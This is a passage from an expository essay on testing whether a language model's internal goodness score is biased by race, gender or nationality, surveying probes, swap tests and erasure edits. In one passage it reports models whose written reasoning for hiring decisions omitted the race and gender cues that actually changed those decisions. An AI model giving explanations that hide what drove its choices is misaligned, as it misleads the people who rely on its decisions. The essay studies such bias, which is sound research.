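If B appears in 30% of the good examples and 50% of the bad ones, and *L* equals *G*, the shift is −20% of the gap, or about −0.7 for the gap of 3.6 in the wallet example. If *L* is instead twice *G*, the shift is −80% of the gap.

The remedy is to include every fitting scenario twice, once with each identity, and give both versions the same label. Then *p* equals *q*, so the formula gives zero. Any remaining shift must come from the swap moving the hidden state along the line between good and bad, not from the sample.

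The tester should do this refit by subtracting averages, because a trained classifier can hide the model's own bias. Suppose the model places every scenario about B lower by 0.3 on the line between good and bad. A classifier that can also detect the group along another line will classify more accurately if it adds the 0.3 back, a correction that subtracting averages can't make. With the classifier, the shift would disappear, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the original sample had caused it.

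Whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions before the researcher fits the probe, has a similar drawback. It reduces the weight of any direction along which hidden states vary a lot, so it can also shrink a shift that reflects the model's own evaluation. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests whitening on probes that judge how two sentences are related, when negation words happen to correlate with one of the answers. The study also combines whitening with an existing method that refits the probe on group-balanced data. Both whitening alone and this combination are useful for building a fairer probe.

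### Facts the model infers

A model may use a person's identity to fill in what the text leaves out. In Törnberg (2026), *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. With Asian names, 17 models rated the person as more intelligent and 18 rated them as less confident. If a scenario says that someone "pushed past" a stranger, a model that associates the person's identity with aggression could interpret the push as assault rather than clumsiness, which would lower the score.

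A tester can check whether the model is inferring a missing fact by stating that fact in both versions, for instance that the person tripped. Extra text can also move the score, so the tester needs a control that adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about the weather. Ambiguous scenarios leave more to infer, so a shift that is large in them and small in explicit scenarios also suggests that the model is inferring something.

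In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) ran this kind of check on a direction for expertise. They computed the direction from expert statements and novice ones ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They gave three instruction-tuned models 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations. After each question, the user mentioned a gender, race, income level, age or education, sometimes along with a relevant occupation. Once a user has said they are a developer, their gender should not change the expertise score.

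In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, stating the occupation typically raised the expertise score and narrowed the differences between groups, as we would expect if the models had been inferring competence from identity. In Gemma-2-9B it often had the opposite effect, so inference about occupation doesn't explain that model's differences. The strength of the evidence is also unclear, because the paper's text reports that demographic details significantly changed the expertise scores, but the caption of the main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race.

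Even if stating a fact such as the finder's income removes the shift, the tester still has to decide whether the model's inference was acceptable. A finder's poverty may make keeping the cash more excusable. But a model that infers poverty from nationality applies a national average to an individual, and its scores will differ by nationality whenever the text doesn't mention income.

### A probe that follows the model's own values

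If a probe accurately measures a model's evaluations, it will also pick up any bias in them. Research on Google's Gemma-3-27B shows how closely a probe can track a model's preferences. In the first version of this work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 10,000 that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues did for lives saved, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from hidden states. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with their utilities at 0.86.

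A probe could predict a model's preferences just by recognising maths problems, if the model likes maths. To rule that out, the researchers changed the model's preferences without changing the tasks. They added system prompts (background instructions to the model) such as "You hate cheese", and measured how much each task's probe score and its chance of being chosen changed. For tasks on the subject named in the prompt, the two changes correlated at 0.95. The probe had not been trained on those subjects or on any system prompts.

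The probe did less well when the model played a character. Its predictions correlated with the preferences of a practical Midwesterner at 0.74 and with those of a villain at 0.38. For a sadist called Damien Kross, who preferred harmful tasks, the correlation was −0.16. The probe followed the model's preferences when they changed moderately, but failed when the character's values were nearly the opposite of the default assistant's.

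*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a later paper by the same team (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), reports a different result, using a new probe and a different pool of 6,000 tasks. The probe's predictions correlated with the same sadist's preferences at +0.24, even though those preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, but a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences would have had a negative one.

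Comparing harmful and harmless tasks gives clearer evidence. Gilg and colleagues put responses that carried out each kind of task into the conversation and read the probe's score at the end. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones for the assistant, but 1.15 higher for the sadist. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about, still scored the harmful tasks lower under the sadist prompt, so the content of the conversation alone doesn't easily explain the reversal.

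These experiments show that a probe can accurately measure a model's preferences and still score harmful tasks above harmless ones. The probes measured preferences between tasks rather than moral goodness, and the experiments didn't swap genders or nationalities. But by the same reasoning, if a model's concept of goodness gives less weight to harm done to Brazilians, an accurate probe's scores will reflect that. Refitting the probe on balanced examples won't remove the bias, because the bias is in the model.

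A probe may not stay faithful after the model is retrained. Gilg and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, to be a sadist instead of prompting it to act like one. A probe fitted on the original model correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe fitted on the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the original's. A tester who retrains a model should therefore refit the direction before interpreting a shift.

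### Testing whether the model uses the shift

The tester can check whether a shift in the score reflects the model's own evaluation by comparing it with the model's verdicts in each scenario. If the verdicts become harsher in the scenarios where the score falls most, the score and the verdicts probably have a common source. If the score shifts but the verdicts don't, the model may be evaluating people differently without expressing it, or the probe may be measuring something the model doesn't use for its verdicts.

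Fuentes and Mueller favour the first possibility in the case of expertise. Race and gender affected the expertise scores but had little effect on how complex the models' replies were. In a separate hiring task with 111 résumés, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers argue that tests of behaviour miss biases in what a model represents.

In Gemma-2-2B, adding the expertise direction to the hidden states raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting it lowered the rate from 95% to 41%. Yet the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Adding or subtracting a direction can therefore change a model's decisions even when the score is a poor guide to the decisions the model makes without that intervention.

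The size of the push matters too. Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. The probability that Gemma-3-27B chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99% as the push went from −6% to +6% of the typical length of a hidden state. For hidden states of length 100, a 6% push is 6 units, 20 times as large as a shift of 0.3, so this result doesn't show what the smaller shift does.

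A better intervention is to undo the shift. The tester takes a scenario about B, adds 0.3 along *w*, and measures the log-odds of each verdict. If this removes most of the difference between the verdicts on A and B, the model was using that part of the hidden state to treat them differently. If changes of the same size in random directions remove just as much, the result is little evidence of that.

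### Caution from later training

Later training to avoid prejudice could also make models favour protected groups, especially when a text names those groups. Several recent studies of hiring fit this account. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks. It detected gender bias in 22 cases, all favouring women, and racial or ethnic bias in 21 cases, all favouring minorities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that models with a stronger preference for Black candidates also tended to prefer women more strongly, which suggests a common cause.

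Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is a more direct test, but the evidence from it is weaker. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that later training made models only about 1.1 to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants, and that a few outliers account for most of this increase. In Gemma 3, the racial difference went from −7.1% to −0.2%, so later training nearly removed a bias against Black applicants rather than creating one in their favour.

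*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz et al., 2026) gave people and eleven models the same short descriptions to judge. In one survey, the people and models played a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. Human participants rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 lower, and the tuned version 0.05 higher. We would expect this pattern from learned caution. But the base version of Mistral 7B already rated trans women 0.17 higher, and tuning barely changed this.

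Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger a favourable response that models learned in later training. As evidence, they note that the same models still gave stereotyped answers to BBQ, a set of questions where the text often doesn't contain enough information to choose between two people. Törnberg's results are similar. Most models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive, but hiring judgments favoured applicants with minority names. A goodness score could also rise for a group when the scenario resembles a discrimination test and fall when it doesn't, which is another reason to use several kinds of cue.

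Training against harmful text could also lower a score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "love" scored above 4, while "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused this low score. If hateful texts often mention a group and receive low rewards, the group's name may get a low reward too. But a group's name is an odd answer to that question, so its low score doesn't mean that a sentence about someone from the group would also score badly.

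Base and tuned models are also hard to compare fairly. In the first preference study, a probe on the base version of Gemma predicted the tuned version's preferences less well, and the difference was largest on topics such as harmful requests. A smaller shift in the base model might mean only that its probe is worse. The tester should fit *w* separately in each version, confirm that it separates good from bad scenarios about equally well in both, and divide each shift by that version's gap between good and bad scenarios before comparing them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests two tests of whether later training overcorrects. One compares a base model with a tuned counterpart whose training data are otherwise identical. The other varies the occupation, to see whether a preference for women holds in stereotypically male jobs as well as stereotypically female ones.

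### Could a country's wealth leak into the score?

People use the word "good" for kind acts, correct sentences and expensive watches. If a model represents these kinds of value similarly, replacing a rich country with a poor one might lower a goodness score because the score is associated with wealth.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested how well models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. They started with 17 acts that ranged from very wrong to very good. They wrote one set of sentences by adding increasing numbers of grammatical errors to the description of each act, and another by adding a background object at four different prices. For example, a kidney donor notices that a nurse is wearing a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. People's moral ratings were almost unrelated to their grammar ratings or to the objects' prices, with correlations of 0.05 in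 both cases.

Many models confused moral value with other kinds of value. When Qwen2.5-7B rated the economic value in each sentence, its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at only 0.30 with price. It also rated grammatically correct sentences as less grammatical when they described something cruel. Some of the strongest models avoided this mistake in their answers. The correlation between economic ratings and morality was 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.6.

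The researchers then built a direction for each kind of value (moral, grammatical and economic) by subtracting averages, and projected the sentences onto all three. In Qwen2.5-7B, moral and grammatical scores correlated at up to 0.75. Moral and economic scores correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. Such correlations appeared in both the base and tuned versions of the models, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

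Moral content distorted the economic ratings, but price hardly affected the moral ones. In every model that gave ratings, the correlation between its moral ratings and price was between −0.05 and 0.01. In the three models with the most detailed analysis, the moral scores in the hidden states didn't follow price either. These results make it less likely that wealth would affect a goodness score.

This doesn't settle the question, because the prices belonged to background objects and not to people. If the moral and economic directions have a cosine of *c*, moving the hidden state a distance *m* along either one changes the score on the other by *c* × *m*. The influence could still look one-sided if the act moves the hidden state a long way and the price of a nurse's watch barely moves it. With a cosine of 0.2, for example, a watch that moves the state by 0.5 along the economic direction changes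 the moral score by only 0.1, while a change of nationality that moves it by 3 would change the score by 0.6.

A tester can check for this by stating wealth and nationality separately, for instance with a rich Norwegian, a poor Norwegian, a rich Malian and a poor Malian. If wealth explains the shift, nationality should make little difference between equally wealthy people. But a finder's wealth can matter morally, so an effect of wealth isn't necessarily a mistake. To isolate leakage, the tester can vary a bystander's wealth instead. That has no bearing on whether the finder should keep the cash, so any change in the score would be an error. The test should cover several layers, because the sign of the correlation in Qwen2.5-7B depended on the layer.

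### The cost when the score is an objective

A shift of 0.3 is small compared with a gap of 3.6, so the score would still reliably separate good acts from bad ones. The shift matters much more if a system chooses whichever plan has the highest score.

Suppose a rescue boat can reach only one of two swimmers, who are in equal danger. The system scores a description of each rescue plan, and each description mentions only the person who would be saved. Saving the swimmer from group A scores 2.0, and saving the one from group B scores 1.7. The system will save the swimmer from group A every time it faces this choice, and would do so even if the offset were 0.001, because only the sign of the offset matters when everything else is equal.

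The size of the shift determines how much chance of success the system will give up to favor one group. Suppose a plan's score rises linearly with its chance of success, from −1.6 for certain failure to +2.0 for certain success. Lowering the score by 0.3 for plans to rescue group B then has the same effect as reducing their chance of success by 0.3 ÷ 3.6, or about 8 percentage points. The system would send the boat to A with a 60% chance of success rather than to B with a 68% chance. Over many such choices, more people would drown than necessary, and the extra deaths would all be in group B.

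Real options usually differ in other ways too, so the offset doesn't always decide the choice. If other differences between the two plans' scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3, an offset of 0.3 makes the system choose A about 84% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.8, it chooses A about 57% of the time.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, five models scored candidates with women's names an average of 0.162 points higher than identically qualified candidates with men's names. The standard deviation of the difference was about 0.74 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, an employer who always picked the higher-scoring candidate would choose the woman in about 59% of pairs.

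The wording of the plans can change the result. If each description mentions both swimmers, as in "the crew saves A, and B drowns", the group offset applies to both plans and cancels out, but a narrower gap between one group's good and bad scores still affects the choice. In the earlier example, the good and bad versions scored +2.0 and −1.6 for A, and +1.4 and −1.0 for B. If the score for a plan is the sum of the scores for what happens to each person, saving A gives 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and saving B gives 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, so the system still saves A.

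Putting both people in one text may also increase the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. Models rated the African-American versions more negatively on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the differences grew when the models rated both tweets together. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Testers should run their swaps in the format the system will use to compare plans.

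One way to protect an objective from these shifts is to score each plan once with each relevant identity and use the average. Plans that differ only in who benefits then get the same score, whatever caused the original shift. But averaging also removes differences that should be there. A plan to give a drug that causes birth defects would get the same score for a pregnant woman as for a man, so someone must first decide which swaps are morally irrelevant.

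## What an unchanged score does not show

If a tester swaps identities in a few hundred scenarios and the score doesn't change, the direction may still not measure goodness. By the three-premise argument, a score that measures goodness should stay the same under a swap. But many scores that measure something else would stay the same too.

### Scores that pass for the wrong reason

A score that gives every text the same number passes every swap. Nobody would fit such a score on purpose, but a widely used bias benchmark rewards something close to it. For BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correct answer is "unknown". Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the bias score for these questions is a product:

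bias score = share of questions where the model picks a person × (2 × share of those picks that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that never picks a person gets a perfect bias score of 0. Li and colleagues tried to reduce bias in Qwen2.5-7B by removing a stereotype direction from its hidden states, and the bias score fell in all 11 categories. In the religion category it fell only from 0.075 to 0.072, while the share of questions where the model picked a person dropped from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by this share shows that, when the model did pick a person, its lean towards stereotypes rose from 0.09 to 0.15. The model also wrongly switched to "unknown" in about a fifth of 1,500 questions whose text contained the answer. Llama-3.2-3B mostly kept answering under the same treatment, so the researchers recommend measuring the answer rate separately for each family of models.

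A score can also stay unchanged because it measures something that identity swaps don't alter. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. They picked out the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Their moral prompts all ended in "is morally", and most of the features responded to the word "morally". Descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. When the word was removed, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level. A score built from these features would stay the same when race or gender was swapped, but it would also hardly change if the prompt described theft.

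Even a random direction can seem unaffected by swaps if the tester reports only the raw shift. In the earlier example, a swap typically shifted the score along a random direction by only 0.125. If replacing a bad act with a good one moves the hidden state by 12 units, compared with 8 for the swap, it typically changes the score along that direction by only about 0.19. The shift from the swap is then two-thirds as large as the shift from changing the act.

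### Edits that should move the score

The tester needs to pair each identity swap with an edit of about the same length that changes the morality of the act, such as "keeps the cash" to "hands in the cash". A pass is convincing if the shift from the identity swap stays within its margin, and the moral edit moves the score in the right direction in nearly every scenario.

Swaps that should change the verdict are especially useful for detecting a score that ignores words for gender. Changing a man to a woman should change the score when a doctor prescribes a drug that causes birth defects, but not in the wallet scenario.

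Moral edits alone still can't show whether a score tracks moral goodness or goodness in general. Keeping a stranger's cash is morally wrong, while forgetting to check a tent before a camping trip and losing a raffle are bad in other ways. The table shows how four kinds of score would respond to different edits.

| What the score measures | Change the person | Keep the cash → hand it in | Forget to check the tent → check it | Lose the raffle → win it |
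|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| The word "morally" | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Goodness of any kind | No change | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Moral goodness | No change | Rises | Little or no change | No change |

Identity swaps alone can't tell these scores apart.

### Moral goodness or goodness of any kind

The main experiment by Liga, Yu and Magnini suggests that the third row of the table is a serious possibility. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion) or evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising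 statistic before citing it). Another set describes things or situations rather than anyone's conduct.

Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four agreed with the intended reading. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 were about the other four standards and 40 were descriptive. On a scale of moral content from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average of 2.8 and the pairs about other standards an average of 0.2.

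Fourteen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters completed each phrase twice, once with "is morally" added and once with "is". The researchers added up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones. A model's preference is this figure for the better version minus the figure for the worse one.

They then looked for the parts of each model that produce the preference, mainly among *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair but copied in one head's output from the better version, and recorded how far the answer moved. A head's share of the effect is that movement divided by the total for all heads. They focused on ten heads per model that had stood out in an earlier search on 73 other moral pairs. If any heads specialise in morality,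 that search should have been more likely to pick them out.

With the word "morally" in the prompt, those heads carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence (ratio 1.00, 97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (ratio 0.90, interval 0.84 to 0.96). Preferences on both kinds of pair also depended on these heads. When the prompt contained "morally", disabling the ten heads removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on the others. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

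The heads also respond to events that involve no conduct. In another set of 58 pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share for these pairs as for pairs about prudence or manners.

The result for directions matters most for a goodness score. The researchers used the standard recipe for a goodness direction, but only on the *non-moral* pairs, the ones about tents and hedges. They took the average hidden state for the better versions and subtracted the average for the worse versions. Adding the result to the hidden state made all 14 models more positive about moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases, by 40 to 240% of the usual difference between the two versions. Directions fitted separately on moral and non-moral pairs had cosine similarities with each other of 0.72 to 0.94.

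If the moral and non-moral directions have a cosine of 0.8, a careless act that moves the hidden state 3.6 units along the non-moral direction lowers the moral score by 2.9. That is most of the difference in score between handing in a wallet and keeping the cash. Such a score could be the same for Canadians and Brazilians and still make a poor monitor, because it would flag merely careless acts such as packing a tent badly. It would be a worse objective, because a system could offset the penalty for a wrong act by doing it prudently and with good taste.

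The models represent the difference between morality and other standards. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", they gave the annotators' standard the highest probability among the five in 81 to 92% of cases. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and other verdicts less or not at all. But when the researchers subtracted the average for non-moral pairs from the average for moral ones, they didn't get a direction for moral goodness. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden state made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it also lowered every kind of evaluation. It seems to represent the topic of morality, whereas the shared direction represents approval.

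These results come from short English phrases, and the researchers mostly read the judgments from words like "good" and "wrong". When the models chose between two options labelled A and B, disabling the ten heads did more damage than disabling any of the random sets, but only in about half of the models. The evidence is still strong enough that anyone testing a goodness direction should include edits about prudence and taste, and check that these edits change the score much less than moral edits do.

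### When a pass doesn't last

A direction can also genuinely pass the test in one setting and fail it in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real résumés for information technology jobs, changing the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In the simple version of the test, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models they tried.

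The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the difference grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first made these differences disappear, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest difference in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points. The differences always favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from one company's description had little effect.

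The models' written reasoning did not reveal that race or gender had affected their decisions. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Some of this growth may arise because decisions can hide small differences. The same change in log-odds moves a 97% chance of an interview much less than a 50% chance, so a harder standard could expose a bias that was already there. A continuous score could reveal that bias even in the easy case, but not a bias that arises only when the context changes how the model represents the applicant. Asking for reasoning removed the differences, which suggests that more than a threshold is involved. The tester should therefore repeat the swaps with the same act embedded in longer texts, such as a police report, an insurance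 claim or a newspaper story.

An unchanged score also means little if the model never represented the identity. The aligned Llama 3 models that Sun and colleagues studied often treated "black" and "white" as colours in ambiguous prompts. When asked to describe their hidden states for these words, they mentioned race 74% less often than the base models. Swapping "black" for "white" in such a prompt could leave a goodness score unchanged because the model represented neither word as a race. To check for this, the tester can fit a probe for identity at the same layer and token where they read the score. If the probe can't detect the identity, the unchanged score isn't evidence of impartiality.

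### Removing identity from the hidden state

A researcher whose direction fails the swap test can make it pass. The simplest method is *projection*, the edit that Lu and colleagues applied to gender in FairGap. It replaces *h* with *h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*, where *v* is the difference between the two groups' averages, rescaled to length one. The score of the edited state is then

*w* · *h′* = *w* · *h* − (*h* · *v*)(*w* · *v*) = (*w* − (*w* · *v*) *v*) · *h*

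The right-hand side shows that, when the edit and the score use the same layer, the researcher could get the same score by leaving the hidden state unchanged and making *w* perpendicular to *v*. If *v* comes from the tester's own swaps, the average shift in the score is exactly zero, regardless of what the model does with identity.

The more closely the two directions align, the more projection shrinks the gap between good and bad scores. If *w* is the difference between the good and bad averages and its cosine with *v* is *c*, projection multiplies the gap by 1 − *c*². It removes 9% of the gap when the cosine is 0.3 and 49% when it is 0.7.

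Projection removes a group offset but can miss a narrowed gap between the good and bad versions' scores. In the earlier example, changing A to B lowered the good version's score by 0.6 and raised the bad version's by 0.6. These changes cancel, so the average displacement has no component along *w*. Therefore *w* · *v* is zero, and projection leaves every score unchanged.

In FairGap, projection made recommendations for women and men less alike, perhaps because it disrupted the later layers. *Affine editing* reduces that risk by moving the component along *v* to a typical value instead of zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose proposed the general method in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024). To neutralise identity, the researcher uses

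*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v* − *b*) *v*

where *b* is halfway between the two groups' averages along *v*. For a score at the same layer, *b* adds the same constant to every scenario and cancels out of every shift. The benefit is to the later layers.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues developed a more careful method in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at someone's group if, and only if, every group has the same average hidden state. Their formula achieves this while changing the hidden states as little as possible:

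*h′* = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average of all the hidden states. *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the part along which the groups' rescaled averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the difference between the groups' averages. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary projection is the special case in which the hidden states already average zero and vary equally in all directions.

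The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to compute the edit. Researchers often confirm that an edit worked by training a new probe and finding that it does no better than chance, but He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this result is automatic on the original data and doesn't show whether the edit works on new texts. Changing a model's output doesn't guarantee that the edit removed identity information either. In an experiment on Llama-2-7B, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used two common methods to switch hidden states from one gender to the other. The model's next-word predictions favoured the new gender in 81% and 93% of cases, but newly trained probes still recovered the original gender in 94% and 99%.

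He and colleagues also prove that removing identity involves a dilemma when identity is correlated with the quantity of interest. They worked with images, including chest X-rays in which a chest tube was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the tube was no longer linearly detectable across the original data as a whole, but it still was among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing that remaining trace would mean giving up the overall guarantee or the linear signal for the diagnosis.

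Their solution is to equalise the groups separately within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The equivalent for a goodness direction is to match A and B once among good acts and again among bad ones. This would catch the narrowed gap, but it can also make the score useless. If the displacements for good and bad acts differ only along *w*, removing both by projection also removes *w*. Every act then gets the same score, so the score passes every swap without measuring anything.

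### Results from edited models

Karvonen and Marks tested affine editing on their hiring task. They computed directions for race and gender from separate synthetic scenarios, then applied the edit at every token and in every layer. In the realistic settings where instructions against bias had failed, differences in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and were always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the directions came from explicit cues in a different kind of text.

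The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Setting the components to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The study covered only Black and white, male and female applicants, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

Steering can also increase the effect it is meant to reduce. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) steered TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used one dataset on urinary infections in children and another on reoffending by criminal defendants. They computed how the hidden states differed when a person's recorded race changed, then used that difference to try to bring the predictions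 for the two versions closer together. The effect of race fell in seven of eight combinations of direction and dataset. In the eighth it rose by 0.165, even though the direction came from the same dataset.

Some directions came from changing only the race entry, and others came from records in which a language model had also adjusted whatever it predicted race would affect, which is closer to Kusner and colleagues' strict definition of counterfactual fairness. Changing race alone gave larger reductions in most cases (0.089 to 0.154) but lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points. With the adjusted records, the reductions were 0.018 to 0.088 and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Anderson and colleagues warn that their method does not certify a model as fair.

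### Training for invariance

Instead of editing a finished direction, a researcher can fit it with a penalty for moving under swaps:

total loss = errors in separating good from bad + *λ* × average of (*w* · *δ*)²

where *δ* is the displacement from each swap and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This covers individual scenarios as well as the average. But a very large *λ* forces *w* to be at right angles to every displacement in the training set, and if those displacements between them cover all the available directions, the only solution left is *w* = 0.

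Demir and colleagues applied a related idea to a whole model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people. It treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but more biased. After that training, it showed the largest differences between groups in yes-or-no decisions. Other models that judged its open-ended answers gave it lower scores for differences in advice, tone and assumed ability, and for unprompted remarks about identity.

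The researchers tried four ways of penalising unequal treatment during training, all of which slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. One method penalised differences in the model's next-word probabilities when the prompt named a different group. It did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse in open-ended writing. When asked what a male change-management executive does, a model trained this way listed ordinary duties, but for a female executive it included "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" in the job. The BBQ benchmark did not detect the problem, since even the model trained with no penalty looked less biased on it than the starting model had. So a model trained to pass one kind of swap test can still fail others.

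### What a forced pass is worth

A test result is evidence for a claim only if the result would probably have been different if the claim were false. Suppose a model with an impartial concept of goodness has a 90% chance of passing the swap test, and a model with a biased concept has a 30% chance. A tester who starts out 50% confident that the concept is impartial should become 75% confident after seeing a pass. But if the researcher has projected out the identity direction first, both models are certain to pass, so the tester should stay at 50%.

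The algebra of projection leads to the same conclusion, because a researcher can make the test pass by adjusting *w* without changing the model. If the model represents theft by a Brazilian as worse than theft by a Canadian, the adjustment removes that difference from the score but not from the model or its answers.

An unchanged score is a little more informative when the edit happens in early layers and the researcher reads the score in a later one, because the layers in between might reconstruct the person's identity from other clues and change the score. Success on new kinds of cue is informative too. Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over from synthetic scenarios to college affiliations, which is good evidence that the directions capture a general representation of race. But this doesn't show whether the unedited model's idea of a good candidate, or a good act, is impartial.

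Removing identity does not always reduce bias, either. Removing a representation of race reduced bias in the hiring task, but adding one reduced bias in the word-association task of Sun and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if the hiring bias came from the model detecting the applicant's race, while the association bias came from other meanings of "black" and "white" that the model never connected with people. A researcher can't assume which kind of bias a goodness direction has.

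A forced pass can still be useful. Removing the offset would stop the rescue-boat system from always choosing the same group, even if no one knows where the offset came from. An employer who needs equal interview rates next month has a similar reason to use affine editing.

But the edit also applies where identity matters. Suppose the scenario where the guard follows a customer around a shop scores −1.5 if the customer is Black and −0.5 if the customer is white, because only the first version suggests racial profiling. An affine edit that neutralises race would pull both scores towards −1.0. The monitor would then understate the profiling and overstate whatever is wrong with following the white customer.

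To avoid this, the researcher has to decide beforehand which scenarios the edit should cover. Demir and colleagues labelled 2,582 pairs of prompts this way. They decided that identity should make no difference in 1,737 pairs, should change the answer in 379, and could reasonably do either in 466. When they penalised unequal treatment only in the first set and trained normally on pairs where identity matters, judges found that the model still used identity well where it was relevant. But with the method that had worked best in open-ended writing, the model answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently. Demir and colleagues say their labels rest on contestable moral claims, and a goodness direction edited according to such labels depends on the same claims.

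Anyone who deploys an edited direction should keep the original and run every swap on both. The edited score shows how the system will treat people, but testing whether the model's own evaluation depends on their name, gender, race or nationality requires the original.
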